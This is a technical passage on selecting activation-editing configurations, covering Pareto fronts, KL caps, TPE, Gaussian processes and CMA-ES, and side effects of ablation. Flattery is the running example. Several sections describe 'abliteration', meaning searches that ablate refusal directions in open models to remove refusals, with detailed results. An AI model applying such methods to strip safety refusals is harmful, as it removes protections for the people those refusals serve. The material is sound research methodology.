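B leaves less flattery than C and also changes the other outputs less, so there is no reason to choose C, whatever one's priorities. B therefore dominates C. No configuration dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. Choosing among them means deciding how much change in the other outputs to accept for a further reduction in flattery.

A weighted sum makes this choice using a weight, λ. B has the lowest sum at λ = 1, and D has the lowest at λ = 0.5. The choice changes from D to B at λ = 0.83 and from B to A at λ = 8.75. The scores don't determine the right weight, and few people have a firm view on how many points of flattery should count as much as one nat of KL.

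A weighted sum can also miss a reasonable compromise. If we add a configuration E that leaves 20% of the flattery at a KL of 0.20, it belongs on the front because no other configuration dominates it. But no value of λ selects E, because B or D always has a lower sum. On a graph of the two scores, E lies above the straight line between B and D.

The scores can also be multiplied. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* chose its layer and strength by multiplying the trait score raised to the power 0.7 by coherence raised to the power 0.3. This matters most when a configuration produces broken text, because a coherence score of 0 makes the product 0. Suppose one configuration scores 100 for removing flattery and 0 for coherence, and another scores 50 and 95. A weighted average with the same weights gives 70 to the first and 63.5 to the second, while multiplication gives them 0 and about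 61. AxBench, a steering benchmark that *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses, gets a similar effect by taking the harmonic mean of its ratings for the target concept, fluency and relevance.

Many studies instead set a cap on damage, reject every configuration that exceeds it, and take the most effective of the rest. With a cap of 0.1 on KL, D is rejected and B wins. A cap of 0.05 would pick A, and a cap of 0.25 would pick E, which the weighted sum could not select. A cap is easier to explain than a weight, but it ignores differences in KL below the limit, so a configuration with a KL of 0.099 beats one with a KL of 0.01 if it leaves even slightly less flattery.

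The cap can be on a measure other than KL. Herbster and colleagues required the model to keep at least 90% of its normal coherence, and *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) allowed at most 5% of replies to fall into repetitive loops. Raj capped the loss on capability tests at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points and required the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval to stay within the cap. With 1,500 questions per test, the 1-point cap is close to the margin of error. For example, an edit that makes 3% of the answers newly wrong and another 3% newly right leaves accuracy unchanged, but it fails the 1-point cap because the margin of error is about 1.2 points. Of the settings that passed during selection, only 37.5% still met both the behaviour and capability requirements on new questions at the 1-point cap, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5.

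Some optimisers also accept two scores and try to improve the whole Pareto front, which lets the researcher choose the weight or cap after the search. Comparing several caps then requires no new trials, and it shows whether the exact limit matters. If a slightly looser cap would remove much more of the behaviour, the limit is worth choosing carefully.

### How far the cheap scores can be trusted

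*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) is the most direct test of these scores. (Abliteration is a nickname for removing refusal by ablation.) Young ran searches on ten open models, with several kinds of edit, to reduce two scores that are quick to compute: a keyword count of refusals and the first-token KL on harmless prompts. Both were measured on a development set, the prompts used for searching and selecting. From each search, Young took the trial with the fewest keyword refusals under a fixed KL cap, which gave 42 edited models.

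Young then scored these models with more demanding measures that had played no part in the search. The held-out test set had 1,322 prompts, 44 of which were also in the dataset the search drew on. An automatic judge labelled refusals on 972 of the prompts, and Young used the other 350, all harmless, to measure the teacher-forced divergence. Five capability tests added about 2,700 questions on knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and programming.

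Across the 42 models, the keyword count differed from the judge by an average of only 0.5 percentage points over the opening of each reply, the part the searches had scored. This average is small because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For a single model, the two measures differed by 7.0 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 25 models. Comparing two edited models by keyword count is therefore risky unless their scores are far apart. An optimiser would be misled by error that varies between trials within one search, but the results don't show how much it varies because Young judged only the winner of each search.

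Editing made the keyword count and the judge agree less. On full replies, they gave the same label about 92% of the time for the unedited models (κ = 0.73), but 72% of the time for the 32 larger edited models (κ = 0.40). Across all 42 models, the keyword count over full replies was 8.4 points higher than the judge's, mainly because long answers often contained a disclaimer near the end, and the judge counted these answers as compliance. For flattery, the equivalent would be a plain answer that ends with "hope that helps with your brilliant project".

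Keyword matching and the model judges disagree on the edited models, and Young had no human labels to establish which is right. A second judge agreed closely with the first (κ = 0.82), but two judges can share the same errors. Young cites an earlier comparison with human labels in which keyword matching reached a κ of 0.37 and the main judge reached 0.61. That favours the judge, although nobody has validated it on edited models.

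First-token KL tracked capability loss less closely than teacher-forced divergence did. Young ranked 56 edited models, including repeat searches and some variants, by each measure of divergence and by change in capability. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a larger divergence always came with a larger capability loss. The correlation was −0.03 for first-token KL (95% interval −0.29 to 0.24) and −0.48 for teacher-forced divergence (95% interval −0.66 to −0.24). The two largest capability losses occurred in models that had met the KL cap.

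The result shows that a low first-token KL does not guarantee that the model kept its abilities. A KL of 3 may well be a reliable sign of damage, even if 0.09 is no worse than 0.03. Every search selected its winner under the same cap on first-token KL, so the comparison mostly left out models with a large KL. Cutting off part of a range tends to weaken a correlation, and teacher-forced divergence had no such cap. Most of the capability changes were also small enough to be partly noise, which would weaken both correlations.

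*CANS* reports that KL is related to capability, but calls it a proxy and not a guarantee. The difference may be due to length, because *CANS* estimates each neuron's importance to the KL by adding up its effects over all the tokens of a continuation. That would fit Young's finding that the measure covering whole answers did better.

The cap also affected Young's conclusions. Young compared two families of edits by how much effectiveness each lost between an older model and its successor. In three of the four pairs of larger models, changing the cap reversed which family lost less on the development set. The cap made no difference in 9 of the 32 searches on the larger models, because no trial above it had fewer keyword refusals than the winner. Young did not test whether searches that used the judge and teacher-forced divergence from the start would have selected better configurations.

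## How does a black-box optimiser decide what to try next?

After each trial, the optimiser has a list of configurations and their scores, and it must choose the next configuration using only that list. Grid search and random search ignore the scores until the end. Other methods use them to choose where to look for a better configuration, and differ mainly in how they do this. Most examples below use a single score, the loss, where lower is better. The loss could be the fraction of flattery left plus a weighted KL divergence.

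### Grid search and random search

Grid search, which tries every combination of a few values of each parameter, is still the usual way to tune activation edits. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* describes manual sweeps as the typical way to choose layers and strengths, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that most researchers find the strength by a compute-intensive grid search. A full sweep in *Sweep Less, Steer More* took 110 steered runs.

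With one or two parameters, a grid is a sensible choice. It covers the range evenly and shows whether the best value lies at the edge, which would suggest that the range is too narrow. But each extra parameter multiplies the number of trials, and many of those trials are wasted if some parameters hardly matter. Suppose the strength of an edit meant to reduce flattery matters a lot, while any of the middle layers will do. A grid of three layers and three strengths takes nine trials but tests only three strengths, whereas nine trials with randomly chosen settings would test nine.

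Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, found that this effect is large in practice. They tuned seven settings of small neural networks that classified images. Eight random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the seven settings had much influence on any one dataset, but these differed between datasets, so a researcher could not have known in advance which settings to leave out of the grid. When the search space grew to nine settings, random search needed 32 trials to beat the grid consistently, and with 64 it found better networks than the smaller space contained.

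The chance that random search succeeds is easy to calculate. If a fraction v of all configurations is good enough, then T random trials find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − v)ᵀ

With v = 1%, the chance is 63% after 100 trials and 95% after 300. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, but it often determines v. If a good configuration needs each of 14 strengths to be in the correct half of its range, v is 1 in 16,384, and 500 random trials have about a 3% chance of finding one. So random search works better than a grid when only a few of several parameters matter, but it does badly when many have to be right at once.

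Random trials are also independent, so they can all run at the same time, and it does no harm to add more later or to lose a few when a machine fails. Bergstra and Bengio recommend random search as the baseline for judging more elaborate methods.

A simple improvement is to search at random first and then look more closely around the best results. *Topological Steering* (2026) tuned its layer and other settings this way. It first ran the unsteered pipeline with many seeds to measure how much the score varied by chance. It then tried a large batch of random configurations and made small changes to the best of them, ignoring any gain too small to distinguish from the chance variation.

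### Tree-structured Parzen Estimator

TPE turns the same idea into a continuous process, in which every new trial uses all the earlier scores. Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues (2011) introduced it in *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. It works as follows:

1. Run some random trials.
2. Sort all the trials by loss. Put the best fraction in a good group and the rest in a bad group.
3. For each group, estimate a density, which is high where the group has many trials and low where it has few.
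4. Draw a set of candidates from the good density, and try the one with the highest ratio of good density to bad density.
5. Add the result to the list and go back to step 2.

To estimate a density, TPE places a small bump, called a kernel, on each trial in the group and averages the bumps. A Gaussian kernel has height exp(−d²/2b²) at distance d from the trial, where b is the kernel's width.

Suppose a search for the best layer to edit against flattery has run eight trials.

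| Layer | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

If the good group is the best quarter of the trials, it contains layers 12 and 14. Layer 13 is one layer away from both, so with a kernel width of two layers, each contributes exp(−1/8), or 0.88, which is also their average. Of the six bad trials, layer 16 contributes 0.32, layer 8 contributes 0.04, and the others add almost nothing, so their average is 0.062. The ratio of the good average to the bad average is 0.88 / 0.062, or about 14.

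| Candidate | Good density | Bad density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 0.88 | 0.062 | 14 |
| Layer 18 | 0.073 | 0.204 | 0.36 |
| Layer 26 | 0.000000008 | 0.204 | Almost 0 |

(The densities leave out a constant that cancels in the ratio.)

Layer 13 is the most promising layer that the search has not yet tried. The ratio is a little higher, about 18, at layer 12, which has already been tried, because the bad trials are further away. TPE can propose the same layer again. That would waste a trial here, but if the search also varied the strength, a second trial at layer 12 would usually test a new strength.

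The ratio has a simple meaning. Let γ be the fraction of trials in the good group, l(x) the good density and g(x) the bad density. By Bayes' theorem, the estimated probability that a new trial at x will land in the good group is

γ·l(x) / (γ·l(x) + (1 − γ)·g(x))

This depends only on γ and the ratio, and it rises with the ratio. With γ = 0.25, it is 83% for layer 13 and 11% for layer 18. Eight trials are too few to make these figures precise, but TPE uses only their order.

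TPE estimates whether a trial will be good, but not how good it will be. In the basic version, layer 14 with a loss of 0.30 has no more influence than layer 12 with a loss of 0.40. *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) compares this version with one that gives better trials more weight. The weighted version was more likely to produce the very best results, but it needs losses on a sensible scale, and a single infinite loss breaks it.

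### Why TPE needs a prior

In the example, two trials determine the whole good density. The ratio is almost zero throughout the upper layers, although the search has tested only a few of them. If nothing changed, the search would stay around layer 13.

Practical versions therefore add a prior to both densities. The prior is one extra component that covers the whole range and, by default, has the same weight as one trial. If the model has 32 layers and the prior is uniform across them, the ratios change as follows.

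| Candidate | Ratio without prior | Ratio with prior |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13 | 14 | 8.5 |
| Layer 18 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Layer 26 | Almost 0 | 0.26 |
| Layer 32 | Almost 0 | 1.25 |

Layer 32 now ranks above layers 18 and 26 because it is four layers from the nearest trial, so there is less evidence against it. Layer 13 still ranks first. But only a quarter of all trials can be in the good group, so as more trials gather around layer 13, most of them have to go into the bad group. The ratio there falls, and eventually an unexplored layer has the highest ratio. In Watanabe's demonstration on a function with several separate low points, the search with a prior moved to a new region each time it had covered a promising one, while the search without a prior stopped exploring once it had found one low point.

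A smaller good group also makes TPE explore more widely, partly because the prior then makes up more of the good density. Bergstra and colleagues put the best 15% of trials in the group. A later version makes the group grow with the square root of the number of trials, so after 100 trials it contains 3 instead of 15. In another of Watanabe's demonstrations, the square-root rule found the best region after about 100 trials and the fixed percentage after about 500.

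Narrow kernels let TPE tune a value finely, but distinguishing a strength of 0.50 from 0.51 is pointless if chance changes the judge's score more than that difference in strength does. Watanabe recommends a larger minimum kernel width for noisy problems. After testing 1,024 combinations of TPE's settings on 51 problems, he also recommends keeping the prior, but the best group size and kernel width varied from problem to problem.

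### How much better than random?

In the original test of TPE, the task was to tune 32 settings of deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network, on two difficult image datasets. The networks had to classify white shapes as convex or not in the first dataset, and identify rotated digits in front of photographs in the second. TPE, random search and a method based on Gaussian processes each had up to 200 trials. A manual search used 82 trials on the first dataset and 27 on the second.

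| Method | Error on shapes | Error on digits |
|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14.13% | 44.55% |
| Gaussian process | 16.70% | 47.08% |
| By hand | 18.63% | 47.39% |
| Random | 18.97% | 50.52% |

Bergstra and colleagues let TPE move beyond the original limits of the search space, an advantage that the Gaussian process and random search didn't have. They don't claim to know why TPE won, but they suggest, among other things, that its inaccuracy may have caused useful exploration.

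TPE also beat random search in a more recent study. In *Parameter-Efficient Deep Learning for Ultrasound-Based Human-Machine Interfaces*, Lykourinas, Pendse and colleagues (2026) tuned a network that recognises hand gestures from ultrasound. With 500 trials each, TPE did better by 3 percentage points. They didn't repeat the searches with new seeds, so some of that gap may be luck.

TPE does not always perform best, and the long unordered lists that Abe and colleagues tested are one exception. Bergstra and colleagues also warn that a method that learns from past trials can be slower than random search if the pattern it finds leads only to a local optimum.

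### Modelling parameters separately or jointly

With several parameters, TPE can build its densities in two ways. The original version estimates a density for each parameter separately and multiplies them. The joint version places each kernel on a complete configuration. For n trials in a group, where x_d is the value of parameter d and x_{i,d} is its value in trial i, the densities are

separate: p(x) = Π_d [ (1/n) Σ_i k(x_d, x_{i,d}) ]

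joint: p(x) = (1/n) Σ_i Π_d k(x_d, x_{i,d})

Swapping the sum and the product makes a difference. Suppose the good group has two trials, one at layer 12 with a strength of 0.4 and one at layer 24 with a strength of 1. The separate version records that layers 12 and 24 are good and that strengths 0.4 and 1 are good, but not which strength went with which layer.

| Configuration | Share of good density, separate | Share of good density, joint |
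|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, strength 0.4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer 24, strength 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer 12, strength 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Layer 24, strength 0.4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If full strength at layer 12 ruins the model's text, the separate version may still propose that combination. A bad trial of it would lower the ratio only partly, because this version also splits bad trials into a layer and a strength.

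Watanabe found that joint modelling did better on nearly all the test problems and recommends it. The exceptions were the 10- and 30-parameter versions of a function with many local minima. Joint modelling generally needs more trials before it helps, because few past trials are close to a new configuration in every parameter at once. If the parameters don't affect one another, combining the best value of each is right, and separate modelling does that from the start.

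The separate version is still the default in Optuna, a popular optimisation library. It is useful partly because it can handle parameters that exist only in some configurations. For example, if a search chooses between editing one and two groups of layers, the strength of the second group has no value when there is only one. Such choices form a tree, hence the "tree-structured" in TPE's name. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020), a review, says that Gaussian processes do better when parameters interact strongly because TPE does not model interactions, but that criticism applies only to the separate version.

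### Searching with two scores

TPE sorts its trials into good and bad, but when each trial has two scores, there is no single order to sort them by. Ozaki and colleagues developed a multi-objective version of TPE that changes how it sorts the trials and how much weight it gives each good one.

The method fills the good group with trials from the Pareto front first. If there is room left, it adds the Pareto front of the remaining trials, and repeats this until the group is full. If a front doesn't fit, the method keeps a subset of it that covers as much area as possible on a graph of the two scores. Each trial covers the area containing all results worse than it on both scores, up to a fixed reference point.

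Take the five configurations from the earlier flattery example and a good group with room for two.

| Configuration | Flattery left | KL | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.02 | Yes |
| B | 25% | 0.06 | Yes |
| C | 30% | 0.09 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 5% | 0.30 | Yes |
| E | 20% | 0.20 | Yes |

With the reference point at 100% flattery and a KL of 0.4, B covers an area of 0.75 × 0.34 = 0.255, the largest of the five, so it goes into the good group first. D would then add 0.020 to the covered area, compared with 0.016 for A and 0.010 for E, so D takes the second place. A and E go into the bad group with C, even though nothing beats them on both scores.

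The method then builds a density for each group and uses their ratio, as before, but gives a good trial more weight in the good density if it adds more area. This method needs no weight λ, and measuring KL in different units would not change which trials enter the good group, provided the reference point changes too. But the good trials now lie far apart, since a gentle edit and a strong edit can both be on the front. A larger good group helps to represent all the regions where good trials lie, and according to Watanabe this is why Ozaki and colleagues used a fixed percentage instead of the square-root rule.

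*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used two-objective TPE to choose activation edits before writing them into the weights. For brevity, one of its behaviours, the first score was the average reply length. After the search, it selected one configuration from the Pareto front.

### Gaussian-process optimisation

TPE models which configurations good trials tend to have, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the loss of any given configuration. The Gaussian process also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, which grows with distance from past trials.

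The prediction depends on how similar the new configuration is to the old ones. A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2b²), the same curve as the TPE kernel. Take only the trial at layer 14, which had a loss of 0.30, and suppose that losses in general average 0.68 with a standard deviation of 0.22. With a single past trial at similarity ρ and no noise,

predicted loss = 0.68 + ρ(0.30 − 0.68)

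uncertainty = 0.22·√(1 − ρ²)

With a width of two layers, layer 13 has a similarity of 0.88 to layer 14, so its predicted loss is about 0.34, with an uncertainty of about 0.10. Layer 18 has a similarity of only 0.14, so its predicted loss is 0.63, with an uncertainty of almost 0.22. The trial at layer 14 has no effect on the prediction for layer 26, which is the general average. With many trials, the calculation uses the similarities between all of them at once.

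The optimiser then needs a rule for turning predictions into a choice. One rule maximises the probability of beating the best loss so far. Another maximises the expected improvement, which also takes into account how large the improvement might be. The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose that after several more trials the best loss is still 0.30, and the model predicts a loss of 0.33 ± 0.03 for another configuration near layer 13 and 0.68 ± 0.22 for an untested layer far away.

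| Candidate | Predicted loss | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near layer 13 | 0.33 ± 0.03 | 16% | 0.0025 |
| Untested layer | 0.68 ± 0.22 | 4% | 0.0038 |

The nearby configuration is more likely to beat the record, but only by a little, while the distant layer is unlikely to beat it but could do so by more. Bergstra and colleagues derived TPE from expected improvement, which explores more than probability of improvement. But Watanabe notes that under TPE's assumptions the two rules are equivalent, with the boundary of the good group as the record to beat. This makes TPE a fairly local method.

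Gaussian processes have several advantages for tuning an edit. They usually multiply the similarities for each parameter, so two configurations count as similar only if both their layers and their strengths are close. This lets the model capture interactions between parameters. It can also include noise explicitly, so one lucky trial doesn't pull the predicted loss all the way down to that trial's value. Finally, it can learn a separate width for each parameter. A very large width means the parameter hardly affects the loss, and Bergstra and Bengio used these widths to find which of their seven settings mattered.

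The main drawbacks of Gaussian processes are their computing time and their difficulty with many parameters. The work for each proposal grows with the cube of the number of trials, while with TPE it grows linearly. In 2011, after 200 trials, a proposal took about 150 seconds with the Gaussian process and 10 seconds with TPE. Watanabe's more recent comparison included HEBO, a Gaussian-process method that had won a black-box optimisation competition. HEBO did better than his tuned version of TPE except on problems with 30 parameters, where it also took 2.5 hours to propose 200 configurations. That is 45 seconds per proposal, which is long compared with a two-second trial but not with one in which a large model has to write dozens of replies. TurBO, which restricts its Gaussian process to a smaller region and moves that region during the search, was very strong on the mathematical test functions.

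Unordered choices are also awkward for a Gaussian process, which needs distances between configurations. The user has to turn a choice such as "which set of example replies produced the direction" into numbers. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, lists natural handling of conditional parameters and ease of running several trials at once among TPE's advantages.

### CMA-ES

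The Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy, or CMA-ES, makes no prediction for individual configurations. It keeps a cloud of samples and moves the cloud towards lower losses. In each round, or generation, it draws a population of configurations

z_i = m + σ·N(0, C)

where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and N(0, C) is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution whose shape is given by the covariance matrix C. It scores them all, moves m towards the best ones, and then adjusts σ and C so that steps like the successful ones become more likely.

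Suppose an edit has one strength for the early layers and another for the late layers, and the cloud is centred on (0.5, 0.5).

| Early strength | Late strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

The new centre is the average of the best two trials, (0.65, 0.35). Both trials raised the early strength and lowered the late one, so C stretches the cloud along that diagonal. In the next generation, samples with a higher early strength will tend to have a lower late strength. CMA-ES learns interactions between parameters in this way, without a separate model of the loss.

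The method uses only the order of the losses, so a few extreme values can't distort the search. Averaging over the better half of a population also reduces the effect of a single lucky trial. However, the method needs many trials, because it learns the entries of C gradually over many generations. C contains 105 separate numbers for 14 strengths and 1,953 for 62.

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, used CMA-ES to search 500 dimensions. They were tuning a prompt made of about 51,000 numbers instead of words, for a language model that they treated as a black box. That was too many numbers to search directly, so they used a fixed random matrix to turn each 500-dimensional result into a full prompt. After 400 generations of 20 configurations each, or 8,000 calls to the model, the method beat handwritten prompts and even methods that used gradients.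 But each call only had to predict one word for a small batch of texts. A flattery trial that needs a few dozen full replies takes far more computing time, so running 8,000 of them would rarely be practical.

The random matrix worked because many different prompts could work. Finding a useful direction at random is usually much harder. *HYPER-ES* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of dimensions grows, even the best of a limited number of random directions becomes almost perpendicular to any one useful direction. In a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.014 with a given target. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) finds, however, that random search can improve a model even in a space with a billion dimensions. The two results are compatible if many directions help a little, because a random change can then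 be useful without pointing at the best one. The second paper argues that its theory also applies to searches for steering directions.

Gu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving CMA-ES directions that are already useful. They computed ten sets of weight changes through short training runs, then searched over 960 numbers that set how to combine them in each of 48 groups of weights. The starting point came from a grid search over settings shared by all the groups. The result beat ordinary training on mathematics problems by about 1%. Activation searches also use another method to find the directions and the optimiser to choose the amounts, although this study changed weights rather than ablating activations.

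CMA-ES works with continuous numbers, so it suits strengths and fractional layer positions but not unordered choices. Standard CMA-ES also takes a single score, so a search with two aims has to combine them. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026), which changes how model-controlled robots move, adds a penalty to the style score whenever the success rate falls below a minimum. It also limits extreme style scores so that a few unusual runs don't dominate.

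### Which method suits an activation search?

The numbers in the table are order-of-magnitude guidance, because they depend heavily on how smooth the losses are and how many parameters matter.

| Method | Trials | Parameters | Discrete choices | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Every combination | 1 or 2 | Easy | No correction |
| Random | Tens to hundreds | Many, if few matter | Easy | No correction |
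| TPE | Tens to hundreds | Up to dozens | Easy, including conditional ones | Wider kernels smooth it |
| Gaussian process | Tens to hundreds | Up to about 15 | Need a numerical form | Part of the model |
| CMA-ES | Hundreds to thousands | Up to hundreds | Poor fit | Averages the best trials |

For one layer and one strength, any of these methods can work, and the choice matters less than the quality of the score. The choice is less clear for a search over 14 strengths with 500 trials, like the one Macar and colleagues ran. TPE is reasonable there, and so is a Gaussian process, because it can handle 14 continuous parameters and its computing time is small compared with that of the trials. CMA-ES would have 50 generations of 10, which may be enough if it starts from a good configuration. Watanabe suggests CMA-ES for purely numerical problems with a large budget, and random search or a model-based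 method such as TPE when some choices are categorical or conditional.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test on activations. They added vectors for 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, to three models with up to 70 billion parameters. The search chose a layer and one of nine strengths, and a judge scored the replies. With the same number of trials, TPE found good configurations more reliably than a grid that visited layers at fixed intervals. A grid with wide gaps could miss the good configurations for concepts where only a narrow range of layers and strengths worked. For other concepts, many neighbouring layers and strengths worked about equally well, so even a coarse search soon found a good one.

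TPE was also quick. On average, it took 13.7 of its 50 trials to reach 95% of the run's best score, though this varied a lot (standard deviation 10.7). This measure doesn't show how close the run's best score was to the best possible one, so a run that settled early on a mediocre layer would look quick too.

This comparison was with a grid search, which is a weak baseline if the useful region is narrow. It covered only two parameters and tested added vectors instead of ablation. The evidence for Gaussian processes and CMA-ES comes from image classifiers, test functions, prompts and weight changes. A grid search can also be made more efficient. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, a method called SteerBoost shortlisted the strengths to try for each prompt and came close to the success rate of testing them all, with roughly half the compute.

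## Why does removing one behaviour disturb others, and by how much?

An edit meant to reduce flattery can also change how a model explains chemistry or writes a wedding toast. The estimated direction usually represents other things besides flattery, and ordinary activations have a component along it even when the model isn't flattering anyone. Some of the resulting damage is avoidable, but some occurs because the model uses the same direction for several purposes.

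### What else the direction carries

Difference in means can't separate flattery from whatever tends to accompany it. Suppose flattery and enthusiasm vary along two directions at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The flattering replies average 3 units more flattery than the neutral ones, and also 1 unit more enthusiasm. The difference is (3, 1), which becomes r = (0.95, 0.32) after rescaling to length 1. Full ablation along r has these effects:

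| Activation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery only | (3, 0) | (0.3, −0.9) |
| Enthusiasm only | (0, 2) | (−0.6, 1.8) |

The edit leaves a tenth of the flattery and also reduces the flattering reply's enthusiasm, though it had none to spare. The enthusiastic reply contained no flattery, but the edit pushes it to −0.6 on the flattery axis, which might make it sound cold. A strength of 1.11 would remove the remaining flattery but make both side effects slightly worse.

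In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) estimated a direction for anger by contrasting angry stories with happy, sad and frightened ones of the same genre and on the same topics. The angry stories contained a lot of shouted dialogue, and the tokens that the direction affected most were closing quotation marks. Ablating the direction removed the dialogue, but the stories then expressed anger through the narration. Even at w = 3, a judge found them about as angry as before.

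Directions for different behaviours can also overlap because the model represents the behaviours in related ways. Raj tested whether this overlap predicts side effects, using steering instead of ablation, on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj added the vector for each behaviour in turn at seven depths and measured the change in the other six, which gave 1,176 measurements across the four models.

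When two directions had a positive cosine, adding one vector tended to increase the other behaviour too, but the rank correlation was only 0.29. The size of the cosine was almost unrelated to the size of the side effect (rank correlation 0.04), so comparing directions is a poor substitute for measuring side effects. Depth mattered more. About two fifths of the way through the layers, adding a vector changed the probability of the answer that matched the other behaviour by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths.

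### The cost of a benign component

Call an activation benign if it comes from text that doesn't show the behaviour, and let c = h·r be its component along the direction. Ablation subtracts wc·r. Since r has length 1, the activation moves a squared distance of w²c². If the benign components have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of c² is μ² + σ², so the expected cost is

w²(μ² + σ²)

Now suppose the edit moves the component towards some other value m instead of towards 0. It subtracts w(c − m)r, and the expected cost becomes

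w²(σ² + (μ − m)²)

This is lowest when m equals the benign mean μ, where it falls to w²σ². With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the costs are:

| Strength w | Towards 0 | Towards the benign mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 2.25 |

Ablation and the alternative reduce the difference between flattering and benign activations equally, even though ablation disturbs other behaviour more. Suppose the flattering activations average 5.5 along r and the benign ones average 3. At w = 1, ablation moves both averages to 0 and the alternative moves both to 3, so either edit removes the difference. At w = 0.5, both edits halve it.

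The larger μ is compared with σ, the more moving to the mean reduces the disturbance relative to full ablation. In the first flattery example, the neutral replies had an average component of only 0.5. If their standard deviation were 1, moving to the mean instead of ablating fully would reduce the mean squared change only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.

The formula measures only how far activations move at one layer. It leaves out the later layers, which may amplify a small movement, hardly respond to a large one or, as noted earlier, partly compensate for the edit. It also doesn't distinguish between a movement that keeps an activation within its usual range and one of the same length that takes it outside that range. When an edit covers many layers, each layer after the first receives activations that the earlier edits have already changed, so the total disturbance isn't simply the sum of what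 each layer's edit would cause alone.

The formula also assumes a single benign mean. The mean at the end of a prompt can differ from the mean in the middle of a reply, and an edit that uses the wrong one makes the (μ − m)² term nonzero.

### What happens at the last layer

Dang and Ngo restricted their analysis to ablation after the last layer because they could calculate its effect exactly there. Only a final normalisation and the conversion into token scores follow that layer.

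The normalisation divides the activation h by its root mean square, which is its length divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions. A component h·r therefore becomes √d times the cosine between h and r. The conversion into scores is linear, so it turns the direction r into a fixed list f with one number for each token in the vocabulary. If s is the list of original scores, the edited scores are proportional to

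s − w·√d·cos(h, r)·f

The constant of proportionality is positive and the same for every token, so it doesn't affect which token has the highest score. The list f does not depend on the text, so ablation subtracts the same list at every step, in an amount proportional to the cosine. This formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited model's reply for 96.1% of prompts.

The same edit can either work or ruin the text. In a small example with a three-token vocabulary, f is 2 for "Brilliant", 0 for "The" and −0.5 for "Here". The amount in the table is w·√d·cos(h, r).

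| Context | Amount | Brilliant | The | Here | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to flatter | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Brilliant |
| About to flatter | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | The |
| About to flatter | 8 | −11 | 4 | 7 | Here |
| Plain answer | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 | The |
| Plain answer | 1 | −1 | 6 | 3.5 | The |
| Plain answer | 8 | −15 | 6 | 7 | Here |

At an amount of 1, the edit removes the flattering opening and leaves the plain answer alone. At 8, "Here" scores highest in both contexts, because the fixed list outweighs what the model would have said. If this happens at every step, the model repeats one word. Gemma 2 9B did almost exactly this in the experiments, repeating "Here Here Here".

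The edit is selective only if activations on benign text have a cosine with r close to zero, and often they don't. Last-layer activations cluster around a common direction instead of scattering evenly around zero. If r overlaps with this direction, almost every activation has a sizeable cosine with r, and the edit changes the scores on all text. This overlap is the μ of the cost formula, expressed as an angle. It can also weaken the edit on its target, because the part of r that lies along the common direction doesn't help separate the behaviour from benign text.

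Centered Ablation subtracts the common direction from r and rescales the result, which brings the average benign cosine to about zero. This slightly reduces the separation between the two sets of activations. In the model with the largest overlap (a cosine of 0.47), the corrected direction kept 88% of the separation.

### Benign answers and collapse

Dang and Ngo used refusal directions to compare plain ablation with two corrections in eight models, always at full strength. One correction was Centered Ablation, and the other kept the original direction but moved the component along it to the benign mean instead of to 0. The table shows the percentage of 100 ordinary answers that each edit rewrote. An answer counts as rewritten if less than half of its text still matched the unedited model's answer.

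| Model | Overlap | Plain | To benign mean | Centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.02 | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.03 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.04 | 35% | 41% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.13 | 68% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.32 | 88% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 46% | 73% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.44 | 44% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.47 | 73% | 72% | 33% |

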